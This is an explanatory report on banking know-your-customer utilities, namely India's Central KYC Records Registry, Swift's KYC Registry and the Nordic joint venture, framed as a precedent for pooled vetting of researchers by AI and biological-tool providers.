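# Shared know-your-customer utilities in banking as a precedent for pooled researcher vetting

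## What banks must check and what a shared utility can take over

Know your customer (KYC) is the banking term for the checks a regulated firm makes to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. The checks are based on a legal duty called customer due diligence, which requires a bank to identify the customer, verify the identity, understand the purpose of the relationship and monitor it. Each bank owes this duty separately, so a company with five banks answers much the same questions five times. Over roughly the past decade, governments and groups of banks have tried to do part of this work once, through shared services called KYC utilities. India has one that its financial firms must use. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, runs another, and six Nordic banks founded a third and later closed it. Companies that sell advanced AI models or biological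 tools have started to vet the researchers who use them. Pooled researcher vetting, in which several providers would use one shared check of a researcher, could run into many of the problems the banks faced.

### The steps of customer due diligence

Banks check customers because criminals use accounts to disguise where money came from, and terrorist groups use them to raise and move it. A bank that lets this happen risks a fine, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), also warns of lost wholesale funding, legal claims, seized assets and management time taken up by investigations.

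The common standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets international rules against money laundering. The recommendations are addressed to governments (FATF, 2012), and each country writes them into its own law, which is one reason banks in different countries ask for different things. The task force has amended them many times, most recently in June 2026, when it changed a rule on sanctions and humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). Under Recommendation 10, a bank must carry out due diligence when it takes on a customer, when a one-off transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, when it suspects a crime, and when it doubts the customer information it has on file. If it cannot finish the checks, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting the matter to the authorities.

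The bank first collects identifying facts. For a company, these are its name, legal form, registered address, the names of its senior managers and the rules that bind it, usually its articles of association. The bank then checks these facts against reliable, independent documents or data. A certificate of incorporation, for example, can confirm the name and legal form. Anyone who signs for the company must prove their identity and their authority to sign.

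Then the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. FATF sets out three steps for this search. The bank starts with anyone who holds a controlling share, which it may define by a threshold such as 25%. If nobody holds that much, or if the bank doubts that the main shareholder is in charge, it looks for whoever controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it records the senior manager instead. The bank doesn't have to do this search for companies listed on a stock exchange with adequate disclosure rules. A customer may declare its owners in writing, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells banks not to rely on the declaration alone.

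The bank then screens the names against sanctions lists, the official lists of people and organisations it may not deal with. Screening is not one of the measures in Recommendation 10. A bank may apply those measures less strictly to low-risk customers, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants every customer screened regardless of risk, and screened again whenever a list changes or the customer gains a new owner or representative. If the bank finds it holds money for a listed person, it must freeze the money without delay or prior notice.

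The bank must also find out what the account is for. It uses all of this information to make a risk assessment, which is its own judgement of how likely the customer is to misuse its services and what extra checks are needed. FATF's examples of higher risk include non-resident customers, cash-heavy businesses, ownership structures too complex for the business, countries under sanctions or with serious corruption, and some entirely remote business. Listed companies and public bodies tend to count as lower risk. These examples are guidance without fixed weights, so two careful banks can assess the same customer differently. For a high-risk customer, the bank may ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval and monitor payments more closely. For a low-risk customer, it may postpone some of the verification or update the file less often. Since a revision in February 2025,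 FATF has required countries to allow and encourage these lighter checks where the risk is lower.

After the account opens, the bank monitors payments to see whether they fit what it knows of the customer. It also periodically reviews and updates its record of the customer, more often for riskier customers. It does not have to identify the customer again at every transaction, because FATF allows a bank to rely on its own earlier verification unless it has reason to doubt it. A bank has no automatic right to rely on another bank's verification, and utilities try to fill this gap.

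To decide what can be shared, it helps to sort the steps into three layers: collecting facts, verifying evidence and judging risk. The facts are the company's name, address, directors and shareholders. The evidence includes the certificate, the passports and the result of comparing them with the facts. It also includes a sanctions search, although a near match between two common names requires judgement. The risk layer includes the bank's conclusions about the customer and its monitoring of the account, since only the bank that runs the account sees all the payments through it. A refresh can affect all three layers. For example, a new director changes the facts, adds a passport to verify and may change the bank's opinion of the company.

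FATF's international standards set nearly the same limit on reliance, which means using another party's completed check in place of one's own. Countries may let banks rely on others to check identity, ownership and purpose, but not for ongoing monitoring. The relying bank stays responsible throughout.

### One exporter at three banks

A hypothetical company in Porto makes ceramic tiles and sells most of them abroad. The founder owns 55%, her brother 33% and a former employee 12%. The company wants a payroll account and a loan from a local bank, letters of credit from a large trade bank, and a dollar account at an online bank in another country. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the shipping papers are in order.

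| Check | Local bank | Trade bank | Online bank abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, legal form, address, directors | Same | Same | Same |
| Certificate of incorporation, articles, founder's and brother's passports | Same | Same | Same |
| Beneficial owners | Founder and brother, at a 25% threshold | Founder and brother, at a 25% threshold | All three shareholders, if the bank sets its threshold at 10% |
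| Purpose of the account | Wages and a loan for a kiln | Payment for shipments | Dollar receipts from buyers |
| Main source of risk | Little beyond the loan itself | The countries where the buyers are | A non-resident customer whom no one at the bank has met |
| Payments to watch | Wages and suppliers | Invoices that do not fit the cargo | Transfers from parties unconnected to the tile trade |

The first two rows make up much of the company's paperwork and are identical across the three banks. The last three rows involve most of the banks' judgement, and one bank can reuse almost nothing in them from another. The ownership row is partly shared, because the shareholdings are the same for all three banks but only one asks for a passport.

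The standard file that Swift designed for companies gives some idea of how big the common part can be. Swift (2020) described it as having 265 data fields and 27 documents, under half of them mandatory, and covering 70–80% of KYC requirements worldwide. A tile maker of this size would probably never fill in all of it. But suppose that a shared file covers three quarters of what each bank wants, and that every item takes the same effort. The company would then prepare three quarters of a set of answers once and a further quarter for each of the three banks. That makes one and a half sets instead of three, which halves its work. Swift's *KYC Registry Info sheet* (2026) puts the registry's coverage at "up to 90%", and at 90% the saving would rise to 60%. Both coverage figures come from the operator, and neither measures the time a bank spends on the judgement itself.

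In practice, banks do even the identical part differently. Marit Bø Bornstein, who ran the Nordic utility, complained that "each and every bank asks the KYC questions in their way", according to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*. Finextra's *SWIFT KYC Registry now open to corporates* reported that company treasurers often have to supply the same data in several formats because rules vary from country to country. In a promotional sheet from Swift (2024), the head of bank relations at Siemens Treasury called the company's KYC work "repetitive, lengthy and cumbersome".

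Bornstein and Swift each had a utility to promote. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central bankers, did not, and it found the same problem in correspondent banking, where one bank provides accounts and payments to another, often in a different country. Its report *Correspondent banking* (2016) cited Swift's count of more than a million such relationships among 7,000 banks. Each bank had to send the same or very similar information to all its correspondents and then keep every copy up to date.

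Being turned away by a bank may be worse for a small exporter than repeating the same checks. When a bank cannot easily tell who a customer is and what risk it carries, refusing the customer is often cheaper. *How a Know-Your-Customer Utility Could Increase Access to Financial Services*, a note on emerging markets, argues that such refusals may fall hardest on small firms, small banks and people on low incomes. If so, a good shared record could help the tile maker more by getting a bank to accept it as a customer than by saving it time.

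### Three designs for a utility

A KYC utility is a shared service that collects, checks or stores customer records for several institutions. The three designs below differ mainly in who fills in each record and who vouches for it.

In a compulsory state registry, financial institutions supply the records. IFSCA (2025), the regulator of India's international financial centre, summarises the rule for the country's Central KYC Records Registry, which receives, stores, safeguards and retrieves electronic copies of the records that institutions obtained from their clients. The first bank collects and verifies the customer's information. Business Standard explains that the next bank can retrieve the file with the customer's 14-digit number. Randhawa (2021), in a presentation on the registry, said it was meant to cut the cost of multiple KYC checks and make one record usable across the financial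 sector. Most of that saving would go to the customer and to every bank after the first, and all of them would depend on how carefully the first bank had done its checks.

In the second design, used by the Swift registry, the customer enters its own data and documents. The customer can be a bank or a company connected to Swift's network. Swift's staff then review the entry, and the customer decides which counterparties may open it, according to Swift's *KYC Registry*. The promised saving is in correspondence, because one file in an agreed format replaces many separate requests, and counterparties receive an automatic notice when something in it changes. No law requires institutions to join, so the saving grows only as more of them choose to.

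In the third design, several banks own a company that does the checking for them. The European Commission (2019) reviewed the Nordic version as a merger case because Danske Bank, DNB, Nordea, SEB, Handelsbanken and Swedbank were taking joint control of a new business to gather and validate KYC information. The banks invested equal shares and began with large and medium-sized companies, according to Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019), so the tile maker might have been too small to qualify even if it had been Nordic. According to Swedbank's *New step taken towards a common KYC infrastructure* (2018), the banks blamed the lack of a standard process for slow transactions, extra administration and added risk. They hoped that one standard and one team of checkers would reduce the burden on themselves and their customers. This design moves more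 work out of the banks than the other two, but it still left the risk assessment with them, as Finextra's *Nordic KYC utility selects technology partners* reported.

Commercial data firms have sold services that combine these features, and at least one included a risk score. According to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, Thomson Reuters' Accelus Org ID validated a customer's documents, added public data and then calculated the score. A bank could use such a score in its own assessment, but it could not delegate that assessment. The committee expected utilities to reduce the repeated sending of documents, improve accuracy, encourage a common template, speed up the process and lower costs. It also called them a starting point for due diligence, because each bank judges risk in its own way and will want some information that no template contains.

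Providers of AI and biological tools similarly repeat one another's checks when they vet researchers. A virologist who applies to two AI developers for restricted model features and to a company that makes DNA to order would give all three the same name, employer and proof of affiliation. Each provider would still have to decide for itself whether it was safe to let her use its product.

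## How India's Central KYC Registry works

India requires financial institutions to send their customers' records to the Central KYC Records Registry and to check it before asking a new customer for documents. Both duties come from the Prevention of Money-Laundering Act of 2002 and the record-keeping rules that the government issued under it in 2005. The government later amended those rules to add the registry and the duty to upload records. Mantratec, a company that sells identification technology, traces the idea for the registry to the Union Budget for 2012–13.

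In a notification of 26 November 2015 (cited in IDFC FIRST Bank's *Central KYC records registry operating guidelines*), the government authorised an existing state-owned company, the Central Registry of Securitisation Asset Reconstruction and Security Interest of India (CERSAI), to run the KYC registry. CERSAI already kept a register of lenders' claims on borrowers' property. It answers to the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services. According to the department's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the section that handles debt recovery tribunals also handles the KYC registry, while a different section handles KYC in general.

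Financial regulators, not CERSAI, set most of the rules on how institutions use CERSAI's records. The central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), writes the KYC rules for banks, and other regulators write them for insurance, securities and pensions. CERSAI draws up the registry's operating guidelines in coordination with these regulators, according to the copy of the guidelines on the website of the pension regulator, PFRDA.

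The registry opened on 15 July 2016 for new accounts held by individuals. RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Know Your Customer) Directions* (2025), the rules now in force for commercial banks, give the dates from which uploading became mandatory. Commercial banks had to upload every individual account opened from 1 January 2017, and the other institutions that RBI regulates had to upload those opened from 1 April 2017. For companies, partnerships and other legal entities, the requirement covers accounts opened from 1 April 2021. A bank uploads an older account when it next reviews the customer or receives new information. The registry has therefore filled with the newest accounts first, and someone who opened an account in 2010 and never changed their details may have waited years for a record.

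### The first bank

Suppose a teacher in Nagpur opens a savings account at a bank branch. She can identify herself with her Aadhaar number, a national ID number linked to her biometrics, or with an "officially valid document" such as a passport, driving licence or voter card. She also gives her tax number, or fills in a form if she has none, and the bank may ask about her work and finances.

The customer brings her driving licence. Under RBI's digital procedure, a bank officer photographs her against a white background, then photographs the original licence. The bank's app stamps her picture with the location, date and time. The officer fills in a form, and the bank texts her a one-time code, which serves as her signature once the bank has validated it. The officer also signs a declaration with a code, and the app takes the officer's photograph. An officer then checks that the form matches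 the licence and that her face matches the photo on it.

The bank has ten days from the start of the relationship to upload her record using a standard template. According to CERSAI's *Data Hygiene of Central KYC Records Registry (CKYCRR)* (2025), the template specifies which fields are compulsory or optional and which types of document institutions may attach. The record therefore contains typed facts about the customer and copies of the supporting documents.

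If the teacher's licence shows an old address, she can prove the new one with a recent utility bill, but she must then produce a proper document showing it within three months. The deadline can arrive before she does so, so the bank may well upload the utility bill first and correct the record later.

Next, the registry searches for an existing record of the same person. If it finds none, it creates a KYC Identifier for her, as ThePrint describes. Nainital Bank's *CKYC Awareness* tells customers to expect the 14-digit number from CERSAI by text message or email, and RBI also requires the bank to pass it on. Many customers still don't seem to use the number. In July 2026, ten years after the registry opened, RBI was advising people to know and quote it, according to Business Today's *Tired of submitting KYC documents again and again?* (2026).

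A bank can open an account remotely after a customer confirms an Aadhaar check with a one-time code. RBI caps the customer's deposits in such accounts at 100,000 rupees and lets them run for no more than a year unless the bank completes a fuller check. The bank has to flag the customer's record when it uploads it, and no other institution may open an account based on that record. The registry therefore has to show how the first bank checked the customer as well as what the bank found. Otherwise, another institution could rely on a quick check for a small account when making a large loan.

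### The second bank

Three months later, the teacher applies to another bank for a car loan. This bank must ask for her KYC Identifier or look it up in the registry. A search shows her name, age and photograph, a list of the documents on file, and the dates the record was created and last updated, according to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an independent index of the operator's notices. Business Standard reported that since 20 January 2025, institutions have seen only the last four digits of Aadhaar, tax and other identity numbers at this stage. To see the rest, they must authenticate themselves and download the record.

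With the customer's consent, the bank downloads her record. It must not ask her for the same documents again unless, for example, her details have changed or the record is incomplete. If the record is current and meets the rules, the bank can accept her identity and address without verifying them again.

This provides most of the facts and evidence, but the bank must still judge the customer's risk itself and rate it low, medium or high. RBI requires the bank to keep this rating and the reasons for it confidential, even from the customer, and forbids it to outsource decisions on whether it has complied with the KYC rules. Some people in the industry want the shared record to cover more. Business Today's *Significant challenges remain in building a secure CKYC* reported discussions about adding tax declarations, which an executive at a firm serving investment funds thought would turn an identity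 tool into a broader store of client information.

Companies go through the same steps using their own template. India treats anyone who owns more than 10% of a company as a beneficial owner, so all three shareholders of the Portuguese tile maker would count. The bank must identify each owner and each person who signs for the company. Any of them can provide a KYC Identifier in place of identity papers, so individuals' records can also save the bank work when it checks a company.

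Any pooled scheme has to decide who is responsible for a faulty check. In India, a bank that relied on another institution's check remained responsible for errors until December 2025, when the registry had been operating for more than nine years. RBI then changed the rule for downloaded records. The institution that last uploaded or updated a record is now responsible for verifying the customer's identity and address, and the bank that downloads it is responsible for everything else. The change goes further than FATF's standard, under which the relying bank stays responsible. It is also hard to reconcile with another paragraph of RBI's own Directions, which leaves "ultimate responsibility" for due diligence with a bank that relies on a third party, even if it gets the third party's records from the registry.

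### What the registry checks for itself

CERSAI keeps the records, but the institutions are responsible for verifying them. CERSAI's technical rules cover the form of an upload, such as the required fields, permitted documents and file structure. An upload containing a forged licence could meet all these requirements. The registry relies on the first bank's statement that an officer held the original licence and compared its photo with the customer's face.

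The registry is better placed than any bank to check whether a person already has a record, because no bank can see all the others' files. The check is still difficult with hundreds of millions of people. A man might show a passport at one bank and a voter card at another, with his name spelled differently on each, and comparing document numbers would miss the match. In December 2025, CERSAI told institutions to search on several identifiers before uploading someone as a new customer (*CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*). The government also plans to use face matching to detect duplicates (Sharma, 2025, *AI-powered Central KYC announced in Budget 2025*). Both measures suggest that the original check has let some duplicates through.

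The second bank can therefore see which documents the first bank collected, but it cannot directly see how carefully the first bank checked them. Banks sometimes upload incomplete or illegible records, which makes poor checking obvious. When a record is complete and legible, the second bank has to trust that the first bank, as a regulated institution with the same legal duties, checked the documents properly.

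### When a customer's details change

In 2024 the government amended the record-keeping rules again, and RBI brought its KYC instructions into line that November. The changes affected how institutions retrieve and update records. RBI kept them in its 2025 Directions, which it drew up to consolidate existing instructions "as-is".

The amended rules require an institution to verify a client through the KYC Identifier, according to a summary by the identity-verification company Zoop. If the customer doesn't know the number, the bank has to look for it. RBI's *Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* (2025), a circular from June of that year, repeated the point and called the identifier the "first reference point" for opening an account or verifying identity. Banks had by then been instructed for years to use the registry, so the reminder may mean that many were still starting with the customer's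 papers.

If the teacher moves to Pune, she in principle has to report the move only once. Suppose she tells only the bank that gave her the car loan. That bank has seven days to send her new address to the registry, which updates her record and electronically notifies every institution that has dealt with her. Her savings bank must then download the new version and correct its own file.

RBI's December 2025 rule makes the institution that last updated a record responsible for identity "and / or" address, "as applicable". When the car lender sends in the new address, it becomes that institution. The rule most naturally means that the lender answers for the address and the savings bank still answers for the teacher's identity, but RBI does not say so explicitly. A cautious lender might check her identity again before sending in the change, which is the kind of work the registry exists to avoid.

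### Records held and records reused

By December 2023, the registry held more than 820 million records for individuals and 10 million for legal entities, according to Jain's *CERSAI KYC*, a guide on a financial services company's website. Gupta (2026), in *Central KYC 2.0*, cites CERSAI's own filings as showing about 1.03 billion individual registrations by the end of 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the registry added about 200 million individuals in two years, or more than 250,000 a day.

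Gupta also mentions industry estimates of about 1.2 billion records across all reporting entities, the legal term for institutions with these duties. None of these figures is a reliable count of people, because someone with two records would appear twice.

The number of records in the registry reflects what institutions have uploaded, but it is a poor measure of how often anyone downloads a record and uses it in place of a new check. Download counts can show that institutions have connected their systems and are fetching records, but not how many checks the registry has replaced.

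A bank can download a record and still ask the customer for documents, either because one of the exceptions applies or because its staff are cautious. The count would then include a download even though the customer had filled in the same forms as before. Downloading the record first costs the bank very little. Gupta puts the 2016 fee at around one rupee.

The 2024 rules created another source of downloads. If the teacher had accounts with five institutions, her move to Pune would produce one upload and four downloads without anyone opening a new account. Those downloads spare her from reporting the move to the other four institutions, but the government had promised a different benefit, that a new bank would not have to repeat the first bank's check.

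The ratio of downloads to uploads isn't a reliable measure of how often banks reuse records, because uploads include corrections and records for old accounts that banks are adding as they review them. As that backlog shrinks, the ratio could rise even if banks reused no more records than before.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose institutions make 15 million downloads in a quarter. If 10 million of those follow changes of address, and banks ask for new documents after another 2 million, only 3 million new customers have avoided the paperwork. The download count would overstate that benefit fivefold. A better measure would be the share of new customers whom institutions accept from a downloaded record without collecting any identity document again.

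### The rebuilt registry

The government has been planning a replacement system since at least early 2025. Inc42's *Budget 2025* (2025) reported that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised in her Budget speech on 1 February to roll out a revamped registry by the end of the year. On 2 April, the head of the Department of Financial Services, M. Nagaraju, met regulators and financial institutions to discuss it. According to the official statement, which appears in Tax Management India's *Secretary, Department of Financial Services chairs meeting on revamping of Central KYC* (2025), the aim was to make life easier for people who use financial services. CERSAI is having the system rebuilt under a contract worth 1.61 billion rupees, according to Gupta.

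Institutions now upload records to the registry in batches. Under the new version, CKYCRR 2.0, they will send each record in real time, so a second bank could find a customer soon after the first bank finishes its checks. Customers will approve each download with a one-time code, and the system will mask Aadhaar and tax numbers by default. A search will return a separate reference ID instead of the customer's real 14-digit number, according to Mantratec.

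Most of these changes improve how the file is delivered and protected, but leave verification to the institution that uploads it. Face matching could go further, since Sharma reported that the government wanted to use it to verify identities as well as to find duplicates. If CERSAI does this, it will begin to check some of the information it now accepts from institutions without checking.

The launch has slipped repeatedly. The Budget speech had promised the new version in 2025, but CERSAI didn't issue operating guidelines for it until December of that year. In July 2026, the Free Press Journal's *Indian Banks, Insurers To Launch Unified Customer Identification System In August* reported that banks and insurers would start using the system the following month. CERSAI published instructions for joining on 4 August and scheduled a trial with mock data for 10–14 August. Later that month, Gupta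 said that banks and insurers would go first, and that mutual funds and brokers would follow once the securities regulator had finished its rules.

The system had still not launched on 2 December 2026, when the finance ministry held a workshop with regulators and other officials. The ministry afterwards called the launch an "immediate priority", according to Business Standard's *Govt eyes immediate launch of CKYCRR 2.0* (2026). It also wanted to connect the registry with the separate KYC agencies of the securities market, and to let Indians abroad and foreign investors complete their checks online. Its stated goal was to let customers who had completed KYC once use the resulting number at institutions under any financial regulator, without submitting the documents again. This was already the registry's purpose in 2016. Workshop participants also found that the regulators still needed to harmonise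 their KYC processes, a task separate from upgrading the software.

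## How the SWIFT KYC Registry works

Swift built its KYC Registry for correspondent banking, in which one bank (the correspondent) provides accounts that another bank (the respondent) uses. The customer, usually another bank, compiles its own file for the registry, whereas in India's registry banks compile the files on their customers.

Suppose a bank in Tbilisi wants a dollar account in New York and euro accounts in Frankfurt and Paris. All three correspondent banks must find out who owns the Tbilisi bank, what services it offers, who its customers are and how it guards against money laundering. Regulators do not specify which information satisfies this duty, so, as Swift explained in *How big is your KYC data?* in 2017, each correspondent asks for a long list of documents and data based on its own policies and risk tolerance. The Tbilisi bank receives three different lists with some of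 the same requests.

Some correspondents also send staff to visit the banks they check. Euromoney's *Swift reveals documentation to be included on KYC register* reports that, before the registry opened, Justine Walker of the British Bankers' Association said banks were making more visits to institutions in countries that seemed risky. The visits took both sides a lot of time. In 2016 Swift estimated that checking a single counterparty cost a global bank up to tens of thousands of dollars a year. If the New York bank earns less than that from the Tbilisi account, it has a good reason to close the account.

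### Who built it and who can join

In 2002, twelve years before Swift opened its registry, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that writes guidance on financial crime, encouraged the creation of an international due diligence registry. Six banks later signed a memorandum of understanding with Swift to help design a registry and then use it. WatersTechnology's *Swift Partners with Major Banks on KYC Utility* lists them as Bank of America Merrill Lynch, Citi, Commerzbank, JP Morgan, Société Générale and Standard Chartered.

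The registry went live in December 2014. More than 20 banks had joined by then, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift's KYC Registry Goes Live*. Euromoney reported doubts about whether Swift, a payment-messaging company with no background in compliance, was the right company to run it. Luc Meurant, who headed Swift's compliance services, expected more difficulty reaching the many small banks in emerging markets. Large correspondent banks probably needed the small banks' files most, because they knew least about those banks.

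Swift has since widened the membership. It admitted supervised financial institutions outside its payment network. Under the terms in Swift's *Order KYC Registry*, they may publish and share their own files but cannot read anyone else's, though another page on Swift's website says they have no access at all. In December 2019 Swift opened the registry to companies connected to the network. Finextra reported that 18 corporate groups and 16 banks had tested the service first, with more than 7,000 relationships among them. That figure presumably counts each subsidiary and branch separately, since 18 groups and 16 banks make only 288 group-bank pairs. Swift's *The KYC Registry continues to foster trust across our community* (2021) announced plans to add brokers, asset managers, insurers and lenders, and Swift now lists such firms among the registry's customers.

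### From upload to access

The Tbilisi bank starts with Swift's "baseline", the standard set of data and documents. The baseline has five parts: the bank's identity, its ownership and management, its business and customers, its compliance policies, and its tax details. In 2017 Swift expanded the baseline from 150 items to about 500 to satisfy the strictest regulators, and let each bank choose whether to share a basic or an extended set.

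The answers come from different departments, which slows the work. Until November 2021 a bank had to complete an entire category before submitting any of it, so one missing tax form could delay the rest. Swift then divided the categories into smaller modules that a bank can submit separately. The bank gives some employees the role of "Submitter", as Swift's *KYC Registry onboarding guide* explains, and can require a colleague to check their entries before they go to Swift.

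Swift's operations team checks each submission for missing items, out-of-date documents, and contradictions between the documents and the data. When the team is satisfied, it publishes the file in the registry, but no other institution can open it yet.

The New York bank finds the Tbilisi bank in the registry and requests access. An employee of the Tbilisi bank with the "Granter" role approves or refuses the request. One legal entity grants permission to another, so the Tbilisi bank can give access to a single branch without giving it to the whole banking group. It can also withdraw permission and see which counterparties it has dealt with over the previous 13 months. Withdrawal has a limited effect, because counterparties can download the file while they have access.

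The New York bank then assesses the risk itself and decides whether to open the account. Swift had heard requests for risk scores before the launch, but Meurant told Euromoney that other companies would have to provide them.

Members must keep their files current. If the Tbilisi bank gains a new major shareholder, it uploads the new details, Swift reviews them, and every correspondent with access receives an alert. The registry also warns the bank when a document is about to expire, using the expiry date the bank entered. Some regulations treat certain data as valid for only three to six months, so a correspondent may also ask the bank to confirm details that have not changed.

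### What Swift's check covers

Swift's *Transforming KYC across your banking relationships webinar FAQs* calls the company's review a "qualification process". Staff compare the data with the documents and check that each document has the right content, format, validity date and language. If the Tbilisi bank entered 30% as its largest shareholder's stake but its ownership chart showed 40%, Swift should notice, though it could miss a false figure that appeared in both places.

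Swift can usually validate the static data in a bank's file, such as names and addresses. It cannot validate in the same way what the bank declares about its own behaviour, including the services it offers, the countries where it operates and how it trains its staff to spot money laundering. Swift says these declarations make up most KYC data. A shared vetting service would face the same problem if a laboratory declared its biosafety training.

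Swift compares these declarations to statements on a bank's website. They are still useful because every correspondent that opens the file sees the same answer. The Tbilisi bank could not use the registry to tell a correspondent in New York that it had no customers in a sanctioned country while telling one in Frankfurt that it had a few.

Swift has offered an optional Traffic Profile that a correspondent could use to check such a declaration. It drew on Swift's own message records to show a bank's dealings with sanctioned or high-risk countries. The profile did not show the value or volume of the underlying transactions, and it left out payments that travelled by other routes. The bank also chose whether to share the profile, so it could withhold an unfavourable one, although a refusal might make a correspondent suspicious.

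Swift can validate documents only in English, French, Spanish and Dutch. If the Tbilisi bank uploads its licence in Georgian, Swift publishes the original without validating it and checks only the English translation, if there is one. A compliance officer in New York who cannot read Georgian would then be relying on a translation that the Tbilisi bank supplied and that Swift had not checked against the original.

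Swift's promotional language can make the check sound stronger than it is. In its 2017 paper, Swift told banks that they could rely on the accuracy and validity of the registry's data, but also warned that regulators hold correspondents responsible for the accuracy of what they collect, and that a bank cannot outsource this responsibility. Euromoney had concluded before the launch that banks would have to double-check the information, though verifying a detail should take less work than finding it. Meurant wanted Swift to make clear "exactly what we have and have not checked".

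### The Wolfsberg questionnaire

A shared file saves little work if every correspondent asks different questions. In 2004 the Wolfsberg Group published a common questionnaire of 27 questions about banks' defences against money laundering, which banks filled in and often posted on their websites. By the mid-2010s it had 28 questions and had become much less useful. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance* (2018), the large banks that cleared payments had come to depend on their own longer questionnaires, written to satisfy stricter supervisors.

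In October 2015 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures suggested, in a draft report on correspondent banking, that a body such as the Wolfsberg Group compare the KYC utilities' templates and work out a data set that all of them could collect. The Wolfsberg Group responded by rewriting its questionnaire. It combined its member banks' forms with the question sets of two utilities, then removed duplicates and questions that produced documents nobody reviewed. British and American regulators commented on the result and urged the Wolfsberg Group to ask for answers about each legal entity, which it did. Earlier forms had covered a whole banking group at once.

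The group released the new form in October 2017. Sayre (2018), a writer for the compliance website SanctionsAlert.com, counted 110 questions, about four times as many as before. The questions cover ownership, products, sanctions, bribery, staff training, transaction monitoring and audit. The current version, which the group announced in *Publication of the CBDDQ, FCCQ, Guidance, Glossary and FAQs* (2023), adds a section on fraud. The bank first gives its legal name, address and date of incorporation, then states whether it is publicly traded, state-owned, privately owned or owned by its members.

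Most of the questions about products have yes-or-no answers, and a shared glossary defines the terms, so a compliance officer with 50 respondent banks can easily compare their answers. Comparison was much harder when one bank described its sanctions screening in a paragraph and another attached a 40-page policy. The form still allows free text, because the group thought yes-or-no answers alone would not give a correspondent enough information. The group also insists that no answer is right or wrong in itself. A "no" can mean that a bank lacks a control or that it doesn't offer the service that would require one.

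Swift adapted its baseline to the updated Wolfsberg questionnaire so that members could answer every question within the registry, according to Treasury Management International's *Swift aligns KYC Registry with updated Wolfsberg Due Diligence Questionnaire*. This also made Swift's access controls more useful. A completed questionnaire now reveals so much about a bank's defences that a criminal could use it to get around them, so the Wolfsberg Group does not expect banks to post it online. The group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* tells correspondents to get it from a KYC utility or directly from the respondent.

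The respondent's head of correspondent banking and its group head of financial crime compliance or money laundering reporting must both sign the form. Their signatures make it harder for the bank to blame a junior employee for a false answer, but the bank is still attesting to its own answers.

The group recommends that banks review their answers every 12 to 18 months and update any material change as soon as reasonably possible. Correspondents review most of their higher-risk relationships every year, so a form within the recommended period can still be too old for the next review. When the group publishes a new version of the form, completed forms remain valid, and each correspondent decides when its respondents must switch. The Tbilisi bank might have to complete the new version for its New York correspondent while its Paris correspondent still accepted the old one.

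### What correspondents still ask for

The Wolfsberg Group calls the completed form the first step in a risk assessment. It lets correspondents ask further questions but tells them not to add these to the template, so that the template stays the same for everyone. The extra questions depend on the services the respondent wants, the countries it serves and the nature of the relationship. A correspondent may also want to visit the respondent.

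Swift too accepts that direct requests will continue. It attributes them to local rules, the customer's risk and the product, and adds that banks and companies like to stay in close contact on some topics. Members can upload extra documents and message each other through the registry, so some of these exchanges take place inside it, but they still take up the respondent's time.

The committee identified another gap that a longer template might not fill. Correspondents want to know where a respondent does business and with whom, including which other banks it serves. Some banks the committee interviewed thought they had to know their customers' customers, but were unsure how far this obligation went. For example, the New York bank could not tell from the Tbilisi bank's file whether it should also investigate the wine exporter behind a particular payment.

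Even a few questions left out of the registry file add up when a bank has many correspondents. Suppose the Tbilisi bank has 20, and its file covers 90% of what each one asks, the most Swift claims. Counted the same way as the tile maker's paperwork, the work comes to 2.9 full sets of answers instead of 20, and the extra questions account for two of those 2.9. The saving is large, but it assumes that all 20 correspondents use the registry. If ten insist on their own forms, the total rises to 11.9 sets.

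### Members and usable files

Swift reported that the registry had more than 2,500 members after 18 months and more than 4,500 after three years. By March 2026, it was reporting over 8,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories. An undated product page gives two figures, over 7,700 institutions and, further down, almost 6,000 financial institutions. The lower figure also appears in an older Swift page, *Answers to your questions about KYC Registry*, so it may be out of date. The larger count may also include companies, which could explain part of the difference.

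These totals don't measure how many members have published a complete, current file. An institution creates its account before it contributes anything and may leave its file unfinished. Some members join mainly to read other institutions' files. Under the terms on Swift's ordering page, users that are not supervised financial institutions can read banks' files but cannot publish their own, although on other pages Swift invites companies to contribute. A member could also have published a full file three years ago and not updated it since.

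In 2017 Swift said that the registry's members accounted for 75% of the messages on its network. This was good evidence that the large banks had joined, but the figure could have been just as high if many small members had empty files. A better measure would be the number of files that have passed Swift's review, contain no expired documents and have been read at least once in the past year. Swift could probably calculate this, because the registry stores expiry dates and a record of activity.

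### Official assessments

In the final version of its report, published in July 2016, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures recommended general support for KYC utilities, provided they stored at least a minimum set of accurate and up-to-date information. It was less confident about the existing utilities, which used different templates. A bank would also still have to deal separately with any counterparty that had not joined, and privacy laws in some countries might prevent it from sharing details such as the names of its other correspondents.

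The committee thought that banks would save more if they trusted a utility enough to repeat fewer of its checks. It suggested an independent standard for a utility's systems and controls, with outside accreditation against that standard. Central banks were unlikely to do this work themselves, but another authority, an industry body or external auditors might. The committee also wanted supervisors to make clear how far a bank could rely on a utility. It warned that without this clarity, banks might keep gathering all the data themselves and have much less reason to pay for a utility.

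Supervisors answered part of this request in June 2017. In *Rules on combating money laundering and terrorist financing in correspondent banking* (2017), the Basel Committee announced revised guidance on correspondent banking and account opening. According to the summary *BIS updates guidelines on sound management of risks related to money laundering*, the changes included a passage on KYC utilities and ultimate responsibility. The Committee also accepted in the guidance that an industry-wide questionnaire could be a useful starting point for a risk assessment.

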